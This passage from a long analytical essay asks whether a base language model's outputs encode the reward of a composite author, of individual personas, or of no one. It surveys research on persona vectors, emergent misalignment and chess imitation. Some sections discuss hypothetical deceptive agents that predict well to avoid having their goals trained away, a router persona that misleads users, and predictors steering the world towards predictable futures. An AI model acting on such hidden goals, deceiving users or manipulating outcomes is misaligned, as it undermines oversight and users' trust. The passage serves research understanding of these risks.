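Each version does best on its own domain, and Li and colleagues conclude that a prompt can direct the reward. The scores far below 50% matter just as much for the composite-author view. With the entertainment instruction, the reward is higher for the dispreferred response in about 70% of the academic pairs. The academic and entertainment versions differ in accuracy on these pairs by 46 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least 46% of them.

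A defender of the composite author can reply that one person may also judge the same answer differently when writing a lecture than when writing a comedy. That is true, but the defender could give the same reply whatever the results were, because the recovered reward can depend on the prefix in any way. The test therefore does not support a single author over several.

### A shared goal and different mistakes

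The composite reading works best where authors want the same thing but make different mistakes. Suppose ten chess players face the same position, and each plays the best move 40% of the time and a blunder unique to that player 60% of the time. If we read each player as a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1, each prefers the blunder, whose Q is 0.41 higher than the best move's. In the mixture of all ten, the best move has a probability of 0.4 and each blunder has a probability of 0.06, so the best move's Q is 1.90 higher than any blunder's. The composite author's preferences are therefore closer to what all ten players wanted than the preferences recovered from any one player.

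Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for this effect in real games. They trained transformers with about 50 million parameters to continue written records of chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players below a maximum rating, a measure of playing strength. The training data included moves and results, but not ratings or the rules of chess. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

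The researchers varied the sampling temperature, which is separate from α. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable move, which has the highest Q. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

The low temperature is essential. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, a model that samples from the mixture at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player, because its moves are only as good as the players' moves on average. At a temperature near zero, the model instead plays the move with the most support, as in a majority vote. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some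 positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonably and occasionally blunder.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its training data. In common positions, moves varied less in the 1300 data than in the 1000 data, and least in the 1500 data. They suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with random errors added.

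In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with facts. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts true and false beliefs about it, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

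A majority vote repeats any misconception that most people share. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know, because the author weights then favour those who are competent on each subject. In their experiment, a model trained on enough such experts became almost perfectly accurate, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. For two authors, they prove that this condition is necessary, so the author who does better on a subject must also tend to write more about it. The resulting composite author has a lawyer's views on law and a cryptographer's views on codes, and knows more than either.

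When people share a goal, the individuals may also differ little from the composite. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a recent chess model and 14 versions of it, each fine-tuned on the moves of one leading player, past or present. Fine-tuning changed the model's accuracy in predicting that player's moves by −0.5 to +3.2 percentage points, and playing strength stayed within 40 rating points of the starting model's.

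Weaker players, though, often make the same mistakes as each other. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts people's moves from the position and the players' ratings. They collected more than a million positions in which its top prediction for the weakest players is a blunder and its top prediction for stronger players is the best move. If those predictions are accurate, a vote among the weakest players would choose the blunder in all of these positions.

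However, the network represented weak and strong play in much the same way. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal states with about 96% accuracy at every rating. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, the model chose the best move at the lowest ratings 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. This is consistent with the view that weak and strong players are playing the same game with different errors. But the retraining needed examples of the best move, which a chess engine had to identify.

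### When the differences are not mistakes

The same probabilities could come from ten residents writing to their council. Each asks for repairs to the main road in 40% of their letters and to their own street in the other 60%. The composite author again ranks the common choice first. The main road may be a sensible compromise, but ranking it first overrules every resident's first choice, whereas in the chess example it corrected every player's mistake. We can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the composite author has corrected mistakes or overruled preferences. In chess we can use an engine to check which moves were mistakes, but we have no equivalent for road repairs.

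Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by scoring the model and all the players with the same reward function. Without one, whether the model improves on an author can depend on whose reward function is used. Suppose author 1 writes 51% of the letters about the planned road. The mixture then gives letter A a probability of 0.459 and letter B 0.441, so a model with a sampling temperature near zero writes A every time, which removes author 2's preferences from the output as well as the blunders. By author 1's normalised return, the model scores −0.12, better than the −0.38 average of author 1's own letters. By author 2's, it scores −4.61, worse than the −4.33 average of author 1's letters, because author 1 sometimes proposes the smaller road.

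Much of any corpus resembles the chess example more than the road example. Most writers of English agree on how to spell "station" and on what seven times eight is, and their mistakes vary. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, which have correct answers. The composite author still inherits common errors, even on such matters. Chen and colleagues, despite their claim of uniqueness, call the recovered reward "blind to structural logic" because it measures how likely a step of reasoning is and not whether it follows. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for text that matches its learned patterns but is "factually incorrect or socially harmful".

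Even chess fits the composite reading only with an adjustment. A game record is one text, but two people with opposite aims produced it. An agent who chose every move would be trying to win for White on one turn and for Black on the next, so no single preference about the result explains the whole record. The moves share a goal only if we judge each one by the interests of the player making it. That is easy in chess because the record always shows whose turn it is. Ordinary text often doesn't make clear who is writing and what they want, and the composite author's preferences about the next word then depend on how much weight the model gives to each possible writer.

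## The view that each author or character has a reward of its own

The composite author's preferences change with every clue about who is writing, so it may be simpler to assign a reward to each possible writer instead. A base model would then hold many Q-functions, and its logits at any point in a text would blend them, with most of the weight on the writers who best fit the text so far.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes the text in a corpus as written by people who have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and choose words to carry it out. The training data contain only the words, but a model can predict them better if it reconstructs some of what led to them. For example, if a text begins by offering evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a good continuation depends on what else someone with that belief is likely to think. Andreas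 claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these affect the next words much as a writer's state of mind would.

Andreas illustrates the claim with a small neural network trained on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. About a third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of propositions, a third from authors who believed another, and a third from authors who believed both. The articles didn't name their authors, but a simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote as that type would 89% of the time. He concludes that the network as a whole has no beliefs about the invented world, since its articles contradict each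 other, but that it can act like any of the authors.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, apply the idea to AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and imagined AI systems. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. They think it is risky to attribute goals to the model itself but sensible to attribute them to characters in the text it generates. A base model has only been pretrained, so it has many characters and no default one.

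### One Q-function per author

Suppose again that each author i is soft-optimal, with soft Q-function Q_i and soft value V_i. The Q-function of the mixture is then

Q(s,a) = V(s) + log Σ w_i(s) exp(Q_i(s,a) − V_i(s))

Each exponential is the probability that author i would choose token a, and w_i(s) is that author's weight after the prefix s. The model therefore mixes the authors' probabilities, not their Q-values. When one author's weight is close to 1, the model's scores for likely tokens are close to that author's Q-values, apart from an offset that the probabilities don't determine. From that point on, the recovered return ranks plausible continuations roughly as that author would.

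The approximation is much more accurate for words the author would use than for words the author would avoid. Suppose an author with a weight of 0.99 would use a certain word once in 10,000 times, and the other writers would use it once in ten. The model gives the word a probability of about 0.0011, which is eleven times the author's own, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of the weight on other people. For a word that the author would use half the time, the model's probability can be off by at most 0.005. The recovered reward may therefore describe a person's favourite phrases accurately but badly underestimate how strongly the person avoids other phrases.

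### How quickly a text identifies its author

In Bayesian updating, each token multiplies the odds between two authors by the ratio of the probabilities that they would give it. Suppose the actual author's log-probability for each token is on average 0.05 nats (natural-log units) higher than a rival's, a difference of about 5% in probability. These log differences add, so over 100 tokens they total 5 nats, which makes the odds about 150 to 1 in favor of the actual author. After 200 tokens the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

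Individual passages vary considerably around these figures. If the evidence is the sum of many small differences, its variance is about twice its mean, so at 100 tokens the standard deviation is 3.2 nats and about 6% of passages favour the wrong author. An author of one document in a million also has a starting weight 13.8 nats below that of all other authors combined, and would need at least 276 tokens at this rate to reach even odds. The real number is probably much higher, because some of the million rivals will fit the passage well by chance.

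In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small GPT-2 network from scratch on the books of each of eight novelists, including Austen, Dickens and Twain, using about 643,000 tokens per novelist. They then tested each network on books outside its training data. For all eight novelists, and in all ten repetitions, the network trained on the book's own author had the lowest loss per token. The gap in loss between two networks is the same quantity as the 0.05 nats above. This gap was relatively small for L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote *Oz* books, but the method still attributed a disputed *Oz* book to Thompson, as scholars now do. However, these comparisons use a whole book, which is far more evidence than most prompts contain.

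Stropkay and colleagues also tested which kinds of words identify an author. When they replaced every content word with a blank marker, leaving only function words such as "the" and "of", the networks still learned reliable patterns for five of the eight novelists. When they kept only content words, the networks did so for six. A text can thus identify its author through habits that have little to do with what the author wants, and the recovered reward then includes the author's other preferences along with those habits.

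A single model trained on the work of many writers can also be used to identify them. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a Bayesian method that uses pretrained models such as Llama3-70B to compare candidate authors. The review reports an accuracy of about 85% for film reviews and blog posts with ten candidates, compared with 10% for guessing.

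The most striking results come from post-trained models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or other samples of the person's writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

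These figures show how much a text reveals about its author, but they may overstate how much of that a base model uses in its predictions. A post-trained model can reason before it answers, which raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit users it rated a little familiar from 8% at low reasoning effort to 38% at maximum effort. A base model has to give its next-token probabilities without writing out reasoning first. On the other hand, naming an author is harder than writing like them, so a model could continue a text in the right manner without being able to say who wrote it.

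### What stays mixed

Authors who would write the same words keep the same relative weights no matter how long the text gets. In Andreas's encyclopedia, all authors of one type draw on the same propositions, so the network can learn only the type. Real authors can also be indistinguishable until a particular subject comes up. Suppose two people write gardening columns in the same style but disagree about a planned road. A thousand words about roses don't change their relative weights, so the Q-values for the first sentence about the road are still a blend of both authors' Q-values.

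A strict mixture has no component for an author who wrote nothing in the training data. It would instead shift weight towards whichever known author best predicts the new author's words, and that author might share the new author's style but none of their aims. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, 20% of those by authors it rated as moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by unfamiliar authors.

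A short prompt does little to identify its author. At 0.05 nats per token, ten tokens change the odds between two authors by a factor of only 1.6, so the reward for the opening words of a text nearly always reflects many possible authors. An explicit clue can have a much larger effect. Andreas describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues on questions that people online often answer wrongly. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions themselves.

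### Traits and characters inside the network

Any accurate predictor of the corpus would show the behaviour described so far, whether or not it represented authors internally, so researchers have looked inside the networks. In an early example that Andreas recounts, Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had no post-training and was not given the star ratings. The value of one neuron nevertheless indicated with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer liked the product, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

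In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of characters. They had three post-trained models answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. Their "Assistant Axis" is the difference between the average for the model's default assistant and the average for the roles it fully played. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim another identity, sometimes with an invented birthplace and career.

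To test whether the axis dates from pretraining, Lu and colleagues added it to the activity of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the completions mentioned more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious purposes. The main dimensions along which roles differed were also nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma. However, the axis and the role-played text both came from post-trained models. The experiment shows that base models respond to this distinction between characters, but not how much they rely on it when continuing ordinary text.

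The same study suggests how a model might handle an unfamiliar author. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among several hundred role patterns. If characters are combinations of relatively few traits, a network can represent an unfamiliar author as a new combination of those traits rather than as the nearest known writer. The view would then have to describe a family of Q-functions that vary with traits, with a named author as one point in that family.

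Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues summarise, found directions in a network's internal activity, called "persona vectors", for individual traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Adding a vector to the activity produces its trait, and system prompts, examples in the context and further training all move the activity along the same directions. The experiments used post-trained models, but pretraining text also activates the finer concepts that make up the vectors.

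Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, connect the two stages more directly. They recorded the activity of the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on pretraining text and used it to train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity down into separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. They then fine-tuned the post-trained model on insecure code or on bad advice about a single subject, and it gave malicious answers about unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The toxic persona feature became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the post-trained model without this fine-tuning also caused misalignment, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced the problem.

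In a further test, strengthening the toxic persona in the original model, without any fine-tuning, made every set of incorrect advice more probable and almost every set of correct advice less probable. This fits the idea of author weights especially well, because a Bayesian mixture would behave the same way if its weight moved towards characters who give bad advice.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers evidence against this explanation. In the paper, post-trained models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. The characters scored low on care and fairness, but none matched the profile of models fine-tuned on insecure code. This fine-tuning may therefore do more than put more weight on toxic characters. Eight characters are too few to rule out some other character or a blend of several, and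 the result has little bearing on base models, which have had no such fine-tuning.

The internal evidence is thus stronger for traits and broad types of character than for particular authors. None of these experiments recovers a reward for any persona. A reward would rank texts, and finding a direction that makes a network sound sarcastic does not provide such a ranking.

### The novelist and the villain

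The toxic-persona feature responds to quotes from characters, and the reward behind a character's speech could be the character's or the author's. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. They note that writing this requires a model of what Linda and David believe and want, and also of the story's implicit author. David chooses the reference only within the story, since the author chooses every word of it.

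The two rewards can conflict. For example, a novelist writing a villain's speech to a prison guard may want it to sound like the villain but also to serve the plot, which requires readers to learn the villain's plan. The novelist's return for a speech is then the log-probability that the villain would say it, plus a bonus for its usefulness to the plot.

| Speech | Probability for the villain, as the novelist imagines him | Plot bonus | Probability that the novelist writes it |
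|---|---|---|---|
| A threat that would work | 0.90 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A boast that reveals the plan | 0.05 | 4 | 0.74 |
| A plea for mercy | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |

The training data reflect only the last column. The recovered return is 1.11 higher for the boast than for the threat, although the villain prefers the threat by 2.89. Someone who took the speech as evidence of the villain's aims would conclude that he wants to get caught. The plot makes no difference between the threat and the plea, so the recovered difference between them equals the villain's full preference of 2.89. The calculation would return the villain's reward for all three speeches only if the novelist cared only about fidelity to the character.

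The words therefore serve the novelist's aims, and the villain's aims affect the words only through the novelist's. We also can't separate the two sets of aims using the speech alone, because the last column would be the same if the villain were a compulsive boaster and the novelist had no plot to advance. Other scenes in the book may help, but the same novelist wrote those too.

Reading many novels would average out the needs of particular plots, but it would leave whatever novelists have in common. Marks and colleagues started the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a post-trained model, with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed the phrase with "making paperclips". They consider it very unlikely that post-training encouraged such a goal. Stories about AI takeover often feature that goal, so the completion reflects what writers have found useful to say about dangerous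 machines.

A model can also produce a character who doesn't know answers that the model can give. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary study in which a post-trained model, Claude Haiku 3.5, was told to answer as a preschool student. When asked for the square root of 27, it replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, it answered correctly. The instruction activated internal features for young children, which in turn strengthened features for not knowing an answer. The high score for "I don't know" reflects how other people would portray a child, since few preschool children have published answers to such questions.

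### Quotation, editing and forum threads

The speaker of a quotation is real and has aims outside the text, but someone else chooses which words to repeat. That choice skews the recovered reward, as reposting and filtering do. Suppose a politician makes a gaffe in 1% of sentences, and journalists are 50 times as likely to quote a sentence with a gaffe as one without. About a third of the quoted sentences then contain gaffes, so the reward recovered for this politician's quotations favours gaffes much more than the politician does. Unlike with the villain, an analyst could correct the error by consulting full transcripts.

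A base model might keep track of such layers. Wang and colleagues found one feature that responds mostly to sarcasm in reported speech and another that responds mostly to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. The two are related but distinct, which suggests that the network represents something about who is speaking and how, as well as the tone.

An editor who only accepts or rejects drafts acts like the journalist, but one who rewrites sentences becomes a second author of the text. Desai and colleagues asked post-trained models to judge separately who had supplied a document's ideas and who had written its prose. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 was right about the prose in 94% of cases and about the ideas in 97%, averaged over the four combinations of human and AI. Its worst score was 81%, on the prose of documents in which an AI had written or reworded a person's ideas. A single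 text can thus carry evidence of two authors, one who cared about its content and another who cared about its wording. A mixture with one author per document can represent such a pair only by counting them as an additional author.

In a forum thread, the authors take turns, and usernames usually show where one stops and another starts, so the weights can shift abruptly at the start of each post, as they do between moves in a chess game. But a thread also breaks an assumption behind the Q-function, because it contains words that the poster did not choose. Suppose someone asks for help, and half of such questions receive a useful answer and half an insult. If we treat the whole thread as one agent's work, the two outcomes have equal recovered returns, as though the agent were indifferent between them, even though the person asking preferred the useful answer. To recover that person's reward,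 we would have to treat the replies as events in the environment, infer no reward from their frequency, and use only the person's own words as evidence of what they wanted.

### When the model's own words become evidence

The weights depend on every token in the prefix, including any that the model generated. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, object that a generating model therefore treats its own random choices as evidence. In their simplest example, one box contains a prize and another a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. The records omit what the expert knew, and every opened box in them contains a prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

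Later evidence does not always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert counts its own choice of machine 3 as evidence that machine 3 is the best, which multiplies the odds in favour of machine 3 over any other machine by six. If machine 3 then pays nothing, those odds fall by a factor of only three, so they still double after a failed attempt. In two of the three runs shown, each with twenty rounds, the model mostly played a wrong machine. When it learned only from the payouts and not from its own choices, it settled on the best machine in all three.

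In text, the hidden fact may be who the writer is. Suppose an opponent of the planned road types a neutral opening and has a base model finish the letter. If the first generated sentence happens to support the road, the model's weight shifts to authors who support it, and the rest of the letter supports it too. The recovered reward then describes a supporter of the road, although the only person who wrote any of the letter opposes it.

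This is a serious problem if we want the reward of the person who wrote the prompt, but much less serious if we only want coherent text. As Andreas notes, a model starts without a commitment to particular beliefs and acquires one by chance as it samples, but this affects the rest of the text as if an author had held those beliefs from the start. If the model did not use its own words as evidence about the author, as in the slot-machine remedy, the weights would stay equal after the first sentence, and the letter could change sides halfway through.

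The harm comes when the text has to match something outside it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then continues as though Maxwell were the author, because people who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it. Ortega and colleagues accept that the effect is small when the context already reveals the hidden facts. After a long, opinionated opening, the model's first sentence would change the weights only slightly.

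Douglas and colleagues add that uncertainty about who is acting can distort behaviour even when there are no hidden facts about the world. In their card game, a player makes three choices between diamonds and hearts. Choosing three diamonds always wins, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever the player chooses next. A model that learned from random players and then has to act like a winner starts with a heart two times out of three, because most random players who start with a diamond go on to lose. It chooses its first card as if a less capable player would choose the other two. Asking for the behaviour of successful authors therefore does not give us a good author's Q-function.

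Further training on a model's own output can reduce both problems. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, while the other five varied in a way that the experts knew but the network could not. At first the network was far too confident that its own moves had opened the lock. After it trained on its own attempts, labelled as successes or failures, a measure of this error fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate stayed at about 17%. Post-training may have a similar effect on assistants, because it often includes learning from the model's own output, which base models have not done. However, Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models.

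Generated text can also end up in later training data, making the model one more author with its own weight. Ortega and colleagues warn that training on such text would confirm a model's delusions. If a model had learned the old mixture perfectly and generated documents unaided, adding them to the corpus would not change the mixture. The reward recovered from the new corpus changes only where the model's text differs from what people would have written, such as when the model incorrectly infers something about the person it is writing for.

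## The view that the model only predicts and has no stake in what is said

A base model will continue a letter supporting a new road as readily as a letter opposing one. On the simulator view, this is because the model has no goals of its own. It produces characters who may have goals, and any preferences in the text belong to those characters or to the people who would have written such a text.

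The view takes its terms from janus, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, who in 2022 called models trained to predict text "simulators" and the things they produce "simulacra". Janus compared a simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both players in a chess match without wanting either to win. A good predictor could therefore produce an agent with any goal and any level of competence up to the limit of the model's ability. Janus called this claim the prediction orthogonality thesis, and Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues describe it as "basically right" in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

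In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare a chatbot to an improviser because it does not settle on one character in advance. Their example is twenty questions, in which a person tries to guess an object that the chatbot has supposedly thought of. If the person gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have picked one at the start. Its answers only narrowed the range of objects it might name, and Shanahan and colleagues think a conversation narrows the range of characters in the same way.

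Shanahan and colleagues also deny that the simulator producing the characters has beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". They define the simulator as the base model together with the procedure that samples its tokens. In their view, users who coax a chatbot into making threats have shown that the training data contain threatening people, but they haven't uncovered the model's true character, because it doesn't have one. The paper focuses on base models and warns that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after fine-tuning. Shanahan and colleagues don't find their view very reassuring, because a chatbot that plays a character with a survival instinct could do real harm if it can send email or spend money.

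The game shows that the chatbot did not commit to an object, but not that it has no stake in what it says, because a human player who made up the answers as they went would behave the same way and still have preferences. The case that a base model has no stake in its text depends more on how pretraining works.

### Choosing a token and choosing a distribution

When we read logits as Q-values, we treat each token as an action. But a base model outputs a probability for every token, and a separate program draws one of them at random. We can therefore treat the whole distribution as the action instead. Training then directly supplies a reward for that action. If the model outputs the distribution q and the next token in the author's text is x, the reward is log q(x). This is the log score, and the next-token loss is its negative.

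If p(x) is the true probability of each text, the expected score is

Σ p(x) log q(x) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

The report q affects only the last sum, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best report is the true distribution p.

In the example of the two letter-writers, the mixture gives letters A (for the road), B (against it) and C (for a smaller one) probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A predictor that reports these probabilities has an expected score of −0.95. If it reports 0.98 for A and 0.01 for each of the others, its expected score falls to −2.54. It does best by reporting all three at their true rates. An agent that maximised the recovered return would instead always write A or B, because C's return is 1.50 lower.

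A model whose only goal was a good log score would have no stake in the content of the letters, because the score depends on how often people write something and not on what it says. If we replaced letter C with a threat or a soup recipe that turned up equally often, the best report would still give it a probability of 0.10.

In both decision problems, log p(x) appears: it is the recovered return of text x, up to the usual constant, and the score an accurate predictor gets when x occurs. A high return gives an agent that chooses x a reason to write it, but in pretraining the author has already chosen x, and the predictor can only assign it a probability. A high recovered return therefore doesn't show that the predictor has a stake in anyone writing the text.

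A soft agent with the recovered reward and a program that samples from the predictor's report both write the letters in the proportions 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so we can't tell them apart from their output. The agent varies its letters because its entropy bonus rewards variety, while the predictor spreads its probability to reflect uncertainty about who wrote the letter. For a base model, the second explanation requires fewer assumptions, because the uncertainty comes from the corpus and the log score comes from the training procedure, whereas we added the entropy bonus ourselves.

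### Predicting a writer and being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a writer is a different and harder task than being one. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. Its author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right reaches the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the rest, which is much harder. The word "simulator" can obscure this difference because it may suggest that the model repeats the writer's own thinking.

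Other text is hard to predict because its author had more time or information than the model. People may spend hours on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. A scientist who writes up an experiment has seen the results, but the model has to predict them.

The recovered reward reflects both what writers wanted and what the model doesn't know. A model that can't factor a product has to spread its probability over many possible digits, so the right digit and several wrong ones have similar Q-values, as though the author didn't care whether the multiplication was correct. Similarly, if the model can't tell who won a football match, the two results have equal Q-values, although an honest reporter would have been willing to print only the true one. We should expect this if Q-values are predictions, but it would be puzzling if they were anyone's preferences.

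Yudkowsky also points out that an actress playing an error-prone person has to work out which errors that person would make, but needn't be error-prone herself. Similarly, a model could predict a writer's greed or spite without being greedy or spiteful.

Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to its comparison between perfectly predicting the internet and ordinary human performance. One noted that perfectly predicting the signals in a human retina would also be extremely hard, so we learn little from the comparison. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who thought that training on human text could never produce superhuman abilities. Another reader pointed out that the argument describes the training task and doesn't establish what kind of system the training produces.

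The argument does show that a model could predict writers by methods they never used, so accurate prediction doesn't require the model to share their goals. This is compatible with the simulator view, even though Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulator". Janus claimed that a model learns how text tends to continue, as a physicist learns how objects tend to move, which doesn't require a detailed copy of the writer's mind.

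Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable model has to predict more than authors. A model that simulated only one author at a time would do poorly, they argue, because what people write depends on their surroundings and on other people. They use a "camera" as an analogy for the whole process that turns events in the world into training data, in which people write about the events, websites publish the text, and engineers scrape it, filter it and split it into tokens.

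On this account, copying and filtering are part of the process that produced the data the model predicts. They mislead only someone trying to infer the writers' preferences from that data.

Hubinger and colleagues also show how easy it is to mistake a prediction for an opinion. They gave GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When the title instead presented the document as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. The two titles usually belong to different kinds of document, which explains the two responses more simply than a change in the model's own views would.

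### What could lie behind the personas

Pretraining rewards a good log score, but a network can score well for more than one reason. Hubinger and colleagues list several possibilities for a highly capable model. It might be an agent that wants good scores. It might be a deceptive agent that wants something else and predicts well only so that training won't change its goal. Or it might produce predictions without any further aim.

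If all of these predicted the training text perfectly, they would give the same probabilities and so have the same recovered returns. In our example, a deceptive agent that secretly wanted the road built would still give the letter against it a probability of 0.45 while it hid this goal. The inverse soft Bellman calculation would return the logarithm of the mixture, which would be the same without the hidden goal. The recovered reward is therefore not evidence for or against a model having aims of its own.

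Hubinger and colleagues think that pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent. Any network that predicts text well needs a detailed model of the world, and once it has one, the goal of predicting the next token takes very little extra information to specify. A goal such as satisfying human preferences takes much more, so training for that goal might more easily produce a network that has some simpler goal and only pretends to have the intended one. Pretraining also does little to make a network learn about its own situation, which it would have to understand to deceive anyone. But a network has to represent long-term planning to predict people who plan, and further training might adapt that machinery to other uses. These arguments are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues hope that tools for examining the inside of networks will help check them.

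Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on where the goals in a model's behaviour come from. They focus mainly on AI assistants, so not every view applies to base models.

| View | What has goals | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The network itself, which plays a persona for its own ends | After post-training; only extreme versions include base models |
| Router | A simple mechanism that selects personas | Arises during post-training |
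| Actor | A persona that plays another persona | Possible in base models and after post-training |
| Narrative | An implied author, or the direction of the story | Possible wherever a model continues a story |
| Operating system | Only the personas | Before and after post-training |

One view compares the network to a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that wears the friendly assistant as a mask. At the other end of the range, the network is like an operating system that runs personas as programs and has no aims of its own. This is the simulator view under another name. Marks and colleagues say that people typically see base models this way. They also mention the more extreme idea that even a base model is an agent using its predictions for its own purposes, but they don't discuss it.

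The router view is an intermediate position. Suppose engineers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, so the model misleads users without any of its characters lying. The switching serves a goal that neither persona has, but that goal came from post-training. In a base model, the weights on different personas also change with the context, but pretraining rewards those changes only when they improve predictions.

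Actors and narratives pose less of a problem for the simulator view, because their goals still belong to something in the text. For example, a novelist who makes a villain boast for the sake of the plot is an implied author whose aims differ from the villain's. A base model has to predict both, but it needn't share the aims of either.

The evidence in Marks and colleagues' paper mostly concerns post-trained models, and it counts against both the view that the model only predicts and the view that it has strong aims of its own. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. A network with strong aims of its own would presumably show them there too. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, also outside a chat,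 it always changed the subject, whereas a pure predictor would have continued the list. Sonnet 4.5 also favoured coin-flip results that led to tasks it preferred, which its base model typically did not. Post-training seems to add something beyond prediction, though Marks and colleagues note that the assistant's traits may just have carried over into other text.

### Whether a predictor would steer towards predictable text

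A predictor with no stake in what a text says might still have a stake in how predictable the text is. If our predictor could make every letter A, it could report A with certainty and raise its expected score from −0.95 to 0. It would then have a reason to prevent people from writing anything else, even with no stake in the road.

Hubinger and colleagues describe how a model that forecasts share prices might make its own predictions come true. If investors act on its forecasts, a predicted fall can cause them to sell, which makes the price fall. A model that looked for such self-fulfilling predictions would be choosing among possible futures and would favour those that are easy to forecast. These need not be good futures, since, as Hubinger and colleagues observe, living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

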